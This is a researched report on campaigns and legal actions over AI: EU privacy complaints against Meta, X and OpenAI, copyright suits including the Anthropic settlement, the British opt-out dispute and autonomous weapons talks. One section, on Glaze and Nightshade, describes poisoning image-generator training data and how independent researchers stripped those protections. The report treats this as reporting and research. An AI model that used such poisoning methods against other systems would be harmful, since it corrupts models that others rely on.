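On 14 June Meta paused its plans, which removed most of the urgency. A week later one regulator told noyb that it would not open an urgent procedure because of the pause. Hamburg's regulator had already declined, and Austria's refused in August, according to noyb's *C081-06 Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*. Over the summer the Italian, Austrian and Norwegian regulators forwarded the complaints they had received to the DPC in Dublin, which noyb had hoped to bypass.

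In September the DPC asked the Board for an opinion on AI training, so that regulators across Europe would take the same approach. In December 2024 the Board set out criteria for judging such cases. It did not rule out legitimate interest as a basis for training, according to Agence Europe's *DPC approves use of users’ public personal data for Meta AI training*. This was a setback for noyb, whose main argument was that training required consent.

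Meta announced in April 2025 that it would start training on 27 May. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), published on 21 May, lists the changes Meta had made by then. Meta had notified all users in both years and given them longer notice. Its objection form was easier to use, worked inside the apps and had been open for over a year. Meta had also added filters to the training data and to the model's output, and it had to give the DPC a report on how well the safeguards worked. The DPC neither declared the training lawful nor forbade it.

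The consumer advice centre of North Rhine-Westphalia, a German state, then asked a Cologne court for a temporary injunction against Meta. noyb was not a party, but it sent Meta a formal demand to stop and threatened a class action. The court heard the case on 22 May and refused the injunction the next day. According to noyb's *Meta AI* (2025), Schrems pointed out that an interim injunction requires much more proof than an ordinary case, so the consumer group could still win the main proceedings.

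The legal scholar Paulina Jo Pesch criticised the ruling in *AI hot mess*, arguing that the judges had relied too heavily on the DPC's statement and on informal assurances from a Meta manager in California. The statement was a single page that cited no GDPR article and had appeared the night before the hearing. Pesch drew on the accounts of two people who had been in the courtroom, one of them on the losing side, and reports that the accounts agreed. During the hearing Hamburg's regulator announced an urgent procedure against Meta, but he dropped it on 27 May, citing the judgment and the need for a consistent European position. Meta began training the same day. In August a second German court dismissed a Dutch foundation's application because the matter was no longer urgent.

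The pause may have helped Meta in the Cologne case. The court reasoned that users could expect Meta to train on anything they posted after 26 June 2024, when Facebook told them of its plans. By May 2025, Meta could point to almost a year of notice and a working objection form, and it would have had neither if it had started training on schedule.

The DPC issued a decision on 16 March 2026 in one of the cases noyb filed in June 2024, and noyb lists that case as lost in its log, without the reasons for the decision. noyb had received a preliminary draft in April 2025, a month before the training began, and had filed arguments against it. Its remaining option is a collective action, which EU law lets approved non-profits bring on behalf of large groups. noyb calculates that damages of €500 for each of Meta's 400 million European users would total €200 billion, but it was still assessing whether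 to sue, according to its annual report.

### Did the complaints cause the pause?

noyb wrote in its annual report that its complaints had prompted the Irish regulator to halt Meta's plans. The DPC's account leaves the complaints out. In that version, it reviewed what Meta had sent in March, identified several problems and told Meta about them, and Meta then paused. Each had reason to tell the story its own way, since noyb depends on donations and the DPC has often faced accusations of being soft on technology companies.

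On the day of the pause, Meta blamed a request from the DPC on behalf of the other European authorities and objected that they had known of its plans since March, according to The Irish Times' *Meta pauses AI plans for Europe after Irish regulator request* (2024). If that is right, the regulators had three months to ask for a delay but asked only in the week after noyb filed complaints with eleven of them. The Norwegian complaint has a section headed "Likely agreement with the Irish Data Protection Commission", so noyb evidently believed in early June that Ireland had accepted the plan.

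The complaints may not explain the timing, because the new policy was due to take effect on 26 June and a regulator with doubts would naturally raise them before then. Meta's silence about noyb proves little about whether the complaints influenced it, since a company would rather admit to obeying a regulator than to giving in to campaigners.

The DPC's request was the immediate cause of the pause. The complaints probably led the DPC to act sooner or more firmly, because they put eleven regulators under pressure to act on their own if Ireland did not. But the evidence for their influence is weaker than in the GPT-4o case, where OpenAI itself named user feedback as the reason.

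Meta also conceded less than it seemed to. Four days after the complaints, it said that it would train only on public content and would exclude children's accounts. This looked like a retreat because noyb had warned that the new policy also covered private data. According to the DPC, however, the plan Meta had described in March was already limited to adults' public content. The lasting gains were better notices, a better objection form and some technical filtering. These help people who want to object, but Meta still doesn't ask for consent.

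### X and Grok

In May 2024, X began using Europeans' posts to train Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, without warning its users. Some learned of it from another user's viral post. Consumer organisations complained, and in August Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the country's High Court for an urgent order against X, according to Pinsent Masons' *Irish proceedings remind firms of data protection obligations when developing AI*.

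noyb filed complaints in nine countries only after the DPC had gone to court. Euronews (2024) reported its claim that X had taken the data of more than 60 million people without informing them. Schrems thought the DPC was avoiding the main question. From what he had heard of the hearing, the regulator was objecting to X's safeguards and its lack of cooperation, and not to the training itself, according to Neowin's *NOYB hits X with nine GDPR complaints for bad AI training practices*.

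X agreed to suspend the disputed processing permanently, and the court case ended on that basis in September. The case was the first time a lead authority had used such powers over AI, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). X's undertaking is firmer than Meta's pause, because X gave it to end a lawsuit, while Meta had always meant to resume.

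noyb's nine complaints cannot have caused the DPC's lawsuit, which came first, though the earlier complaints from consumer groups may have contributed. The undertaking also left open whether X had been entitled to use the posts. In April 2025 the Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into that question, and in May 2026 noyb still listed at least one of its own complaints against X as pending.

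### Italy's case against ChatGPT

The quickest changes to ChatGPT came from a case that no campaign started. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, opened an investigation on its own initiative after reading press reports, according to its eventual decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban on 11 April, on condition that OpenAI made a list of changes, and the service returned at the end of the month.

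Within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, given people a way to keep their data out of training and introduced an age check. Cross-Border Data Forum's essay argues that OpenAI would not have taken any of these measures voluntarily. That is hard to prove, but OpenAI had launched ChatGPT four months earlier without them and added them while it was shut out of the Italian market. It was also supposed to run a public information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May 2023, but the Garante later found that it had not.

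In November 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, had explained too little to users, had launched without a system for checking users' ages and had not reported the March 2023 data breach. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet. OpenAI appealed, and on 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the whole decision.

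The judge decided the case on the lead-authority rule, without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. When ChatGPT launched, OpenAI had no establishment in Europe, so any national regulator could act against it. On 15 February 2024 the DPC recognised the company's Irish subsidiary as its European establishment. The Garante then sent the DPC the part of its file on continuing breaches, but kept the part on breaches it regarded as finished, reasoning that they dated from before the DPC had any role.

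The Tribunale di Roma (2026) found no legal basis for that division. It relied on a 2019 Board opinion, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the company sets up in Europe before a final decision. The Garante had read the opinion as covering only continuing breaches, because the Board had written that the question "mainly" concerned them. The judge answered that "mainly" does not mean "only", so the Garante should have handed over its whole file in February 2024, as other regulators with open investigations into OpenAI did.

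It isn't clear that anyone can now punish OpenAI for the launch. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations. Theodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, and Giulio Monga, an Italian privacy lawyer, doubt that it can. They argue in *Establish, Then Escape* (2026) that Ireland's authority comes from OpenAI's Irish establishment, which did not exist when the alleged breaches took place. On their reading, a developer under investigation in a dozen countries could defeat every case by opening one European office and having it recognised a month before the first fine.

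In June 2026, PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reported that the Garante could still appeal to Italy's supreme court. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine against* listed no appeal as of 21 November 2026, though it may have missed one.

The fine on OpenAI was the only one any European regulator had imposed over the launch of a generative AI service, but the Garante has since fined another chatbot company. In July 2026 it ordered Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, to pay €158,000, again after an investigation it had opened on its own initiative. The company was late to assess its privacy risks and to appoint a representative in the EU, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. Only companies without a European establishment have to appoint a representative, so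 the rule that saved OpenAI probably did not protect Character.AI.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, claims to have collected more than 60 billion photos from the internet. Its customers, mostly police forces, upload a picture of a face and get other pictures of the same person, with links to the source pages. Privacy groups in several countries complained, and the French, Greek, Italian and Dutch regulators fined the company a total of roughly €100 million. Several also banned it from using their residents' data.

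Clearview did not contest these decisions in the EU and has not complied with them. noyb wrote in its annual report for 2025 that the regulators had found no way to enforce the fines or the bans. Clearview appealed only in Britain, where the case was still before the courts. Because the company has no European headquarters, no lead authority could take over the cases from the national regulators, but those regulators also had no company assets within reach to seize.

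noyb has therefore turned to criminal law. Austria makes some privacy violations a crime, and in 2025 noyb asked Austrian prosecutors to pursue Clearview and its managers, who could face prison if they travelled to Europe. Whether prosecutors will act is uncertain. Clearview nonetheless shows the limits of fines as a measure of success, since the campaign against it won some of the largest penalties on this record and has changed the company's behaviour hardly at all.

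### Changes without rulings

Regulators have changed what AI companies do in Europe several times without imposing a fine that held up. Italy's regulator got a privacy notice and an opt-out from OpenAI, and Ireland's got better safeguards from Meta and an undertaking from X. A Cross-Border Data Forum essay credits the regulators with these changes but finds that formal enforcement has been almost absent. Informal engagement can improve one company's practices, but it does not clarify what the law requires of other companies.

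All three changes came when a regulator was blocking, or about to block, something a company wanted to do. OpenAI was losing Italian users, and Meta and X could not use European posts for training. A pending complaint puts very little pressure on a company by comparison, and the company can often continue the disputed practice until the regulator decides. noyb's best opportunity to put real pressure on Meta was the urgent procedure of June 2024, but the pause removed the grounds for it.

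Most complaints in Ireland do not end in a ruling. By September 2023 the DPC had concluded 1,097 cross-border complaints as lead authority, 83% of them by "amicable resolution", in which the company offers the complainant something and the regulator closes the file, according to Ekō's *Ireland’s data protection regulator caught trying to bury GDPR complaint for Meta*. Ekō campaigns against such settlements, but the figure comes from the DPC. In 2025 the DPC put forward another 163, 41% more than the year before, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2025 Annual Report*. A settlement can be a good result for someone who wants a photo deleted, but it doesn't give a campaign a rule that applies to everybody.

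Some of the delay comes from the companies' right to appeal, which no regulator can remove. Still, noyb's complaints about ChatGPT's errors have spent far longer being transferred and waiting in Dublin than the Garante needed to get its first changes. Speed depended more on whether a regulator was willing to act before reaching a final decision than on the strength of the complaint.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR through a package called the Digital Omnibus. It would give developers firmer grounds for relying on legitimate interest to train AI and would redefine personal data. The proposal was still pending in June 2026. It needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments, and the existing GDPR applies until they adopt it.

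noyb says that fighting the package has taken resources away from its other work. If the proposal passes as drafted, developers will have in statute much of what Meta argued for in Cologne, and complaints like those of June 2024 will be harder to win. noyb expects that it may then have to ask the courts to annul the new law, on the ground that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data and ordinary legislation cannot override it.

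## Have lawsuits by artists and authors changed how AI is trained?

Artists and authors who believe that a developer copied their work can sue it themselves, whereas people who complain under the GDPR must wait for a regulator to act. In the United States, a few of them can sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such suit over books it had downloaded from pirate sites. Lawyers on both sides call that the largest copyright recovery in US history, according to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement*. But the judge had already ruled that training a model on books was lawful, so the authors won money for the way Anthropic got the books and very little say over what it does with them.

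### What a class action can force

A single author rarely has enough at stake to sue a large company. US law lets a copyright owner who registered the work in time claim statutory damages without proving a loss. The usual minimum is $750 per work, far less than a lawsuit costs, though a court can award up to $150,000 for wilful copying. The lawyers in the Anthropic case had worked 22,490 hours by December 2025, at rates of $550 to $2,250 an hour, according to the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

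A class action combines the damages for every work it covers. The class against Anthropic eventually covered 482,460 works, so damages would be $362 million at $750 per work and $72 billion at $150,000 per work. A company facing that range has a strong reason to settle once a judge certifies the class, which lets the claimants sue for the whole group. Certification is the difficult step. Naydonov, Davies and Lee (2025) point out in *Class-Wide Relief* that class actions have been rare in intellectual-property law, partly because questions such as whether one work resembles another need a separate answer for each work.

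A suit can also force a company to hand over internal documents, and most of what outsiders know about Anthropic's book collection comes from internal emails. A court can order a company to stop doing something, which is called an injunction, but usually only after the claimants have won. Claimants who settle get whatever the company agrees to.

Most of these cases turn on fair use, a US defence that allows some copying without permission. A judge weighs four factors:

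1. the purpose of the copying, and especially whether it is "transformative", meaning that it turns the work to a new use;
2. the nature of the work, since a novel gets more protection than a list of facts;
3. how much of the work the defendant took;
4. the effect on the market for the original.

Copyright law is harder to apply to AI training than to more familiar kinds of copying. A critic who quotes three lines of a poem to discuss them has a good defence, unlike a website that posts the whole poem. An AI developer copies entire works for commercial gain, but the public never sees those copies, and the finished model mostly produces material that differs from them.

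### The artists' case against image generators

*Andersen v. Stability AI* was the first copyright class action against generative AI companies. In January 2023 the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, along with Midjourney and DeviantArt, which offered their own image generators. They alleged that Stability had trained on LAION, a dataset of five billion images from across the internet, including theirs. LAION holds only links to the images, so anyone training on it must first download them, and the artists argue that doing so is itself unlawful copying.

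Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the suit in October 2023. McKernan and Ortiz lost their copyright claims because they had not registered their pictures with the US Copyright Office, according to Cleary Gottlieb (2023), the law firm that represents Midjourney. Orrick also rejected the argument that every image from these generators is an unlawful adaptation of the training data, since a claimant must show that a particular output resembles a particular work. Only Andersen's claim that Stability had copied her registered pictures for training survived. She did not yet have to prove that they were in the dataset, and a search for her name on Have I Been Trained, a website built by a group of artists called Spawning, made it plausible enough.

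The artists then filed a new complaint with ten claimants and a fourth defendant, Runway AI, which had helped train Stable Diffusion. They now argued more clearly that the model itself contains compressed copies of their work. They quoted Stability's chief executive as saying that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them. That can't be literally true, because two gigabytes spread over five billion images leaves less than half a byte for each. But a model can memorise some images, and the artists cited academic work in which training images reappeared in the output.

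That was enough for Orrick to let the case go on. In his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), he found it plausible that Stability had induced its users to infringe, and left the question of how the model works for later. He permanently dismissed a claim that Stability's standard software licence had given false copyright information about the artists' pictures. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024), a blog that follows these lawsuits, called the order a very big win for the artists and noted that the companies had not asked him to dismiss the claims over training copies.

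The win let the case continue, but it has moved slowly since. JIPEL, a law journal at New York University, reported after the 2024 order that the trial would begin on 8 September 2026. In February 2026 Orrick moved the hearing on summary judgment, at which either side can win without a trial, from November 2026 to February 2027. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 he moved it again, to 29 September 2027, and that he will consider class certification at the same hearing. There is no trial date. Orrick wrote that he did not expect to allow any more delays.

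The artists asked for both postponements, and Stability opposed the second. Copyright claims against all four companies are still pending, as are trademark-law claims against Midjourney, which the artists accuse of using their names commercially without permission. The case will be four years and eight months old by the time of the hearing, and no judge in it has yet decided whether training on the pictures was lawful.

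### The authors' case against Anthropic

The novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on training within ten months. Its *Order on Fair Use* (2025) describes how Anthropic built its library. In early 2021, co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis, and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror, another pirate site. Chief executive Dario Amodei had wanted to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog" of getting books lawfully.

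Anthropic later became "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books, for legal reasons. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to find another source. Turvey emailed major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. His team bought millions of printed books instead, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

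On 23 June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled separately on three kinds of copy:

| Factor | Copies made to train models | Bought books, scanned | Pirated library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Favours Anthropic | Favours Anthropic | Favours authors |
| Nature of the work | Favours authors | Favours authors | Favours authors |
| Amount taken | Favours Anthropic | Favours Anthropic | Favours authors |
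| Effect on the market | Favours Anthropic | Neutral | Favours authors |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

The authors argued that Anthropic should need their permission to use their books to train a model to write. Alsup replied that people pay for a copy of a book but not each time they remember it or draw on it in their own writing. The authors also warned that models would flood the market with competing books. Alsup assumed this was true, but thought the complaint was no different from objecting that teaching children to write well creates more competitors. In his view, copyright does not protect authors from competition.

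Finally, the authors argued that free training would destroy an emerging market in licences. Alsup accepted that such a market might develop, but held that the law does not entitle authors to it. This is the easiest part of the ruling to attack because the reasoning is circular. Authors can charge for a use only if it isn't fair use, and whether training is fair use was the question he had to decide. *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*, a commentary from the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, accuses him of glossing over the market factor.

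The result also depended on what the authors alleged. They did not claim that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had ever given users copies of their books, and Anthropic used software to filter Claude's output. Alsup wrote that infringing output would have made it a different case.

The scanned books were an easier question because Anthropic had bought each one and replaced the paper copy with a digital copy that it did not share. Anthropic defended its pirated library by arguing that it needed the copies for training and that training was lawful. Alsup noted that the company had kept the books even after deciding never to train on them, and had planned to "store everything forever". He ordered a trial on the pirated copies and the resulting damages.

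### The price of a pirated book

In July 2025 Alsup certified a class of authors and publishers whose books Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries. Anthropic asked an appeals court to review that decision, but in August, before the court answered, the two sides signed the outline of a settlement. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, gave it final approval on 20 July 2026. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reproduces a calculation by the novelist Courtney Milan of what that means per book:

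| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $1,500,000,000 |
| Lawyers' fees | – $101,561,111 |
| Lawyers' expenses | – $2,635,197 |
| Reserve for running the settlement | – $18,220,000 |
| Awards to the three lead claimants | – $45,000 |
| Left for rights holders | $1,377,538,692 |
| Works with a claim | 440,490 |
| Payment per work | about $3,127 |

The lawyers first asked for $300 million and then for $187.5 million. The judge cut the second figure to $101.6 million, which added about $195 to the payment on each book.

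Many authors will receive only about $1,560 of the $3,127, because the default is an equal split when a publisher still holds the rights. Authors who have regained their rights or self-published keep the full amount. Bloomsbury told investors that the settlement covers 14,087 of its titles, which Writer Beware calculates is worth roughly $21 million to the publisher. Authors on Writer Beware complained that their publishers were collecting money for work they had not written, and one said that a publisher's failure to register three of her books had cost her $4,500.

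The registration requirement excluded far more people than the split annoyed. Anthropic downloaded over seven million copies, but the class covers only 482,460 works. Some of the difference is duplicates, and much of the rest is books that nobody had registered with the US Copyright Office in time or that lacked a standard catalogue number. Owners of those books can still sue on their own, but without timely registration they generally cannot claim the statutory damages that made the class action worth bringing.

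The Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website told claimants to expect the first payments, about 70% of each award, in the week of 23 November 2026. They arrived that week, at $2,203.56 per book, according to Faisal's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (2026). The rest should follow sooner than planned, because Anthropic's IPO made the last $450 million due within 30 days instead of by September 2027, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026). One class member and two law firms that the judge had excluded from the fees appealed, but this did not stop the first payments.

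### What Anthropic must and need not do

Besides paying, Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from the two pirate libraries and every copy made from them, except where the law requires it to preserve evidence. This has little effect on the company, because by the time of the ruling it had bought and scanned millions of books, including every title at issue by the three lead authors.

Several authors asked the judge for a licensing scheme, credit for sources in Claude's answers, the deletion of Anthropic's models, or an end to training on scanned books. She refused because all of these went beyond the settlement. Anthropic stated that neither pirate library was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. Alsup had found that the company had trained some models on parts of both libraries, so if both accounts are right, those models had not been released commercially.

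In the settlement, the authors released Anthropic only from claims over its past use of their books as training material, up to 25 August 2025. They can still sue over anything Claude writes, and over anything Anthropic has done since. A developer that wanted permanent permission to train would have had to pay for it separately. In the earlier ranking of results, the settlement counts as a binding agreement, and the judge kept the power to enforce it, but the only practice it requires Anthropic to change concerns files the company no longer needs.

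About 91% of the eligible works had a claim by April 2026, an unusually high rate for a class action, and owners withdrew only 1,802 works. Some of those who withdrew evidently want more, and a hundred authors and publishers, including the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel, have filed their own suits, according to Writer Beware.

### Why piracy was the lever

Part of the reason is that Alsup ruled that training was lawful, so the plaintiffs could not win damages for it. But piracy would probably have been the stronger claim even if he had not ruled on training.

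The authors' claim was the same for every book, because it concerned the downloading of pirated copies. They did not have to prove that any output resembled a particular novel, the kind of question that usually defeats class certification. Anthropic had also downloaded catalogues of titles, authors and ISBNs from both sites, so the lawyers could match files to owners. The lawyers in the artists' case must deal with billions of images, most of them presumably unregistered, and with the unresolved question of what a model stores.

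The evidence of intent was also unusually strong. Damages rise steeply for wilful copying, and the emails suggested that Anthropic's leaders knew what they were downloading. No judge was likely to accept that Anthropic had to steal the books, since it later showed that it could afford them by buying millions.

The same facts limit what other campaigners can copy. A developer can avoid Anthropic's mistake by buying used books, and authors earn nothing from second-hand sales. If other courts follow Alsup, training lawfully on a novel may cost a few dollars. They may not follow him, because a trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges and the case settled before a higher court could review it.

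### Meta, Getty and the German songwriters

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same district reached a similar result for different reasons in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued over the training of Meta's Llama models. Chhabria ruled for Meta on fair use, but only because the authors had offered hardly any evidence that Llama harmed their sales. He thought a flood of machine-written books could well count as market harm, and he rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren because a child can't quickly produce countless competing works. Authors with better evidence might therefore win on training. The plaintiffs' separate claim that Meta had shared pirated books while downloading them survived, and in October 2025 ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) listed a hearing on it for 2 April 2026.

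Well-funded organisations, rather than individual artists or authors, brought the most closely watched European cases. Getty Images, a picture agency that sells licences, sued Stability AI in London. It dropped its main claim, over training, during the trial in 2025 because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. In November the High Court rejected most of the remaining claims, holding that Stable Diffusion is not an "infringing copy" because it does not store the pictures. Getty won a narrow trademark claim over its watermark appearing on some generated images, and later got permission to appeal on the copyright question.

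A week after the London ruling, a Munich court reached nearly the opposite conclusion about OpenAI. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German composers, lyricists and music publishers, showed that ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known songs almost word for word. The court held that the models had memorised the lyrics, that this counted as copying, and that the exception in European law for data mining did not cover it. GEMA had proved that the model gave protected text to the public, which the plaintiffs in *Bartz* had not alleged. The judgment was open to appeal.

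GEMA has members, so it is closer to a union than to Getty, though those members include music publishers as well as songwriters. The New York Times, Universal Music and Concord, a music publisher suing Anthropic, are companies defending their property. Their suits may help individual artists by making unlicensed training riskier, but they are not grassroots campaigns. *Bartz* is a mixed case. Three writers brought it and the Authors Guild, a membership organisation, helped trace the books' owners, but two commercial law firms ran it and publishers will take a large share of the money.

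### Did the suits change how developers get their data?

Anthropic switched from pirated to purchased books before the authors sued it, so their suit didn't cause the change. It hired Turvey in February 2024, six months before the suit. Earlier suits may have had an influence. John Grisham, Michael Chabon and Silverman had all sued AI developers by late 2023, and a company that was already nervous "for legal reasons" would have noticed. But the order doesn't date Anthropic's change of mood, and any competent lawyer could have warned it about piracy without those suits.

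Licensing deals have multiplied since 2023, and lawsuits are one reason among several. OpenAI signed an early deal with the Associated Press in July 2023, within weeks of the first suits by authors, which suggests that the talks began before the suits. Licences also give developers clean text, paywalled archives and current news, which they might want regardless of the law. The link between lawsuits and licensing is clearest where a deal ended a suit. In October 2025, Universal Music and Udio, which makes a song generator, announced a settlement together with an agreement to license Universal's music.

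Individual creators have gained less from these deals, because a developer would rather sign one contract with a publisher than 10,000 with novelists. HarperCollins, however, offered authors a deal in November 2024. A technology company would pay $5,000 to train on a book for three years, and authors who chose to take part would get half. That $2,500 is more than the roughly $1,560 that an author with a publisher gets from Anthropic, and it pays for permission in advance. Under their 2026 contract, Hollywood's writers got only notice of such licences and a meeting.

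Lawsuits had even less to do with opt-out tools. In December 2022, Stability promised to exclude from its next major model any picture whose owner objected through Spawning's website. The promise followed months of public anger from artists and came a month before Andersen sued, so protest explains it better than litigation does. Opting out requires artists to find every copy of every picture, and it doesn't affect existing models. In May 2024, OpenAI announced a more ambitious tool, Media Manager, which it said would be ready by 2025, but it missed that date.

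### The British fight over an exception

In December 2024 the British government proposed letting AI developers train on copyright works unless the owner had opted out, and called this its preferred option. Musicians, writers and newspapers campaigned against it together. In February 2025 more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush, released an album of recordings of empty studios, whose track titles spelled out a demand that the government not "legalise music theft". National newspapers carried the same demand on their front pages.

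The campaign's allies in the House of Lords tried to use a data bill to make developers disclose which works they had trained on. The Lords voted for this several times in the spring of 2025, but each time the government used its majority in the Commons to remove it. The bill became law in June without it. The Lords secured only a requirement that ministers publish a report and an economic assessment within nine months.

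By the time that report appeared, in March 2026, the government had dropped its preference for the opt-out and said it no longer had a preferred option. Only about 3% of online respondents to its consultation had supported the original plan. The campaign very probably caused the retreat, since the government announced its preference before the protests and abandoned it after them, for no other obvious reason. But newspaper owners and record companies also opposed the plan, and they have access to ministers that illustrators do not.

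The campaigners prevented a change for the worse, but they did not win disclosure. Existing British law requires a licence for most commercial training, but it applies only to copying that happens in Britain. Getty's experience shows how easily a developer can train elsewhere.

### Glaze and Nightshade

Some artists have tried to protect their pictures with tools that don't require anyone's cooperation. Glaze, released in 2023 by Ben Zhao's group at the University of Chicago, makes small changes to an image that people barely notice but that distort the style a model learns from it. A generator fine-tuned on an illustrator's treated charcoal portraits might learn to produce something closer to abstract painting. Nightshade, from the same group, is meant to damage models. A model that trains on enough treated pictures of dogs may start drawing cats when asked for dogs.

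In their own tests, the Chicago researchers reported that over 92% of the artists they surveyed judged that Glaze had disrupted imitation of a style, and over 85% still thought so after the researchers tried to defeat Glaze. They also reported that Nightshade could corrupt a single prompt in one version of Stable Diffusion with fewer than 100 poisoned images.

Independent tests were less encouraging. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Robert Hönig, Javier Rando, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, 2024) showed that simple, freely available methods, such as enlarging the image with an upscaling program, removed most of the protection. In 2025 another team presented LightShed, a program that recognised Nightshade-treated images with 99.98% accuracy and could remove the changes. These results matter more than the Chicago figures because someone who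 wants to copy an artist's style can choose the method that works best.

Glaze is free and can still deter a casual imitator who does not know the workaround. Its makers have improved it several times and can do so again. But a new version protects only pictures that an artist has not yet posted, and anyone who saved the older ones can wait for a better way to remove their protection.

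## Why has the campaign against autonomous weapons not won a treaty?

Most governments support a treaty on autonomous weapons, but the campaign has worked mainly through a United Nations weapons convention whose members decide by consensus, and Russia and the United States do not want binding rules. In November 2026 the members gave themselves two more years to draft a text, without deciding whether it would be binding.

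### What the campaign wants

An autonomous weapon finds, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention after someone switches it on. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, gives this as the common description. A soldier who steers a drone into a truck by video link is using a remote-controlled weapon. If the soldier instead releases a drone to search a valley for an hour and hit any truck that its software classes as military, the weapon is autonomous, because no person chose which truck to hit.

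Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched in 2013, first called for a ban on all fully autonomous weapons. It now asks for a treaty that would ban some systems and require "meaningful human control" over the rest. The ban would cover every autonomous weapon that targets people, a demand the coalition repeated in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). Under such a treaty, a drone that targets trucks might be lawful, with limits on where and for how long it could search, but one that targets individual soldiers would be banned.

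Many governments also favour two tiers, but their first tier would ban fewer weapons. It would prohibit only those that nobody could use in line with international humanitarian law, the law of war, which requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians. The second tier would restrict all other autonomous weapons. Attacking with a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians is already unlawful, so the governments' first tier would add much less to existing law than the campaign's.

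### A forum where one objection is enough

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons dates from 1980 and has 128 parties. It is a framework to which states attach protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The latest of its five protocols dates from 2003 and covers unexploded munitions left behind after a war.

Consensus in this forum means that no state objects. If 127 states want to "negotiate" a protocol and one does not, the chair cannot settle it by a vote and has to look for wording that the last state will accept. The other 127 must then accept that wording too, or the meeting ends without an agreement.

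The consensus rule puts nearly all the pressure on the majority. A failed meeting produces no new rules, which is what the objecting state wanted, while the states that want rules lose years of work and so have a reason to keep making concessions. An objector doesn't have to oppose regulation openly, since it can delay the agenda or dispute wording.

### Talks and votes, 2014 to 2026

States began informal discussions in 2014 and handed the work to a group of governmental experts in 2017. By 2019 the group had agreed that the law of war applies to these weapons and that humans must remain responsible for using them, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". It had not agreed whether new rules were needed.

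The convention's members hold a review conference every five years, and campaigners hoped the December 2021 conference would open treaty negotiations. It produced only an agreement to keep talking, according to Al Arabiya English's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021). Amnesty International UK blamed Russia and the United States in particular and reported that campaigners were considering a separate process. Fortune (2021) found that some campaigners saw the failure as the best opportunity in years because it gave willing governments a reason to act elsewhere.

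Governments did not start a separate treaty process. Austria and its allies went to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution but resolutions are not binding. Each resolution goes first to the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and gives every UN member a vote, and then to the full Assembly, or plenary. Votes below are listed in the order for, against, abstaining.

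| Year | First Committee | Plenary | What the states asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | A report by the UN secretary-general |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | A finished set of elements, "with a view to future negotiations" |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | | Negotiations on "an instrument" |

The 2026 resolution still had to go to the plenary after the committee's vote on 29 October.

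Stop Killer Robots announced the first two committee results as *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) and *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). These headlines overstated the votes, since neither resolution would have restricted any weapon. The coalition was more candid in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), where it called the third resolution "a modest approach" and regretted that it did not ask for negotiations.

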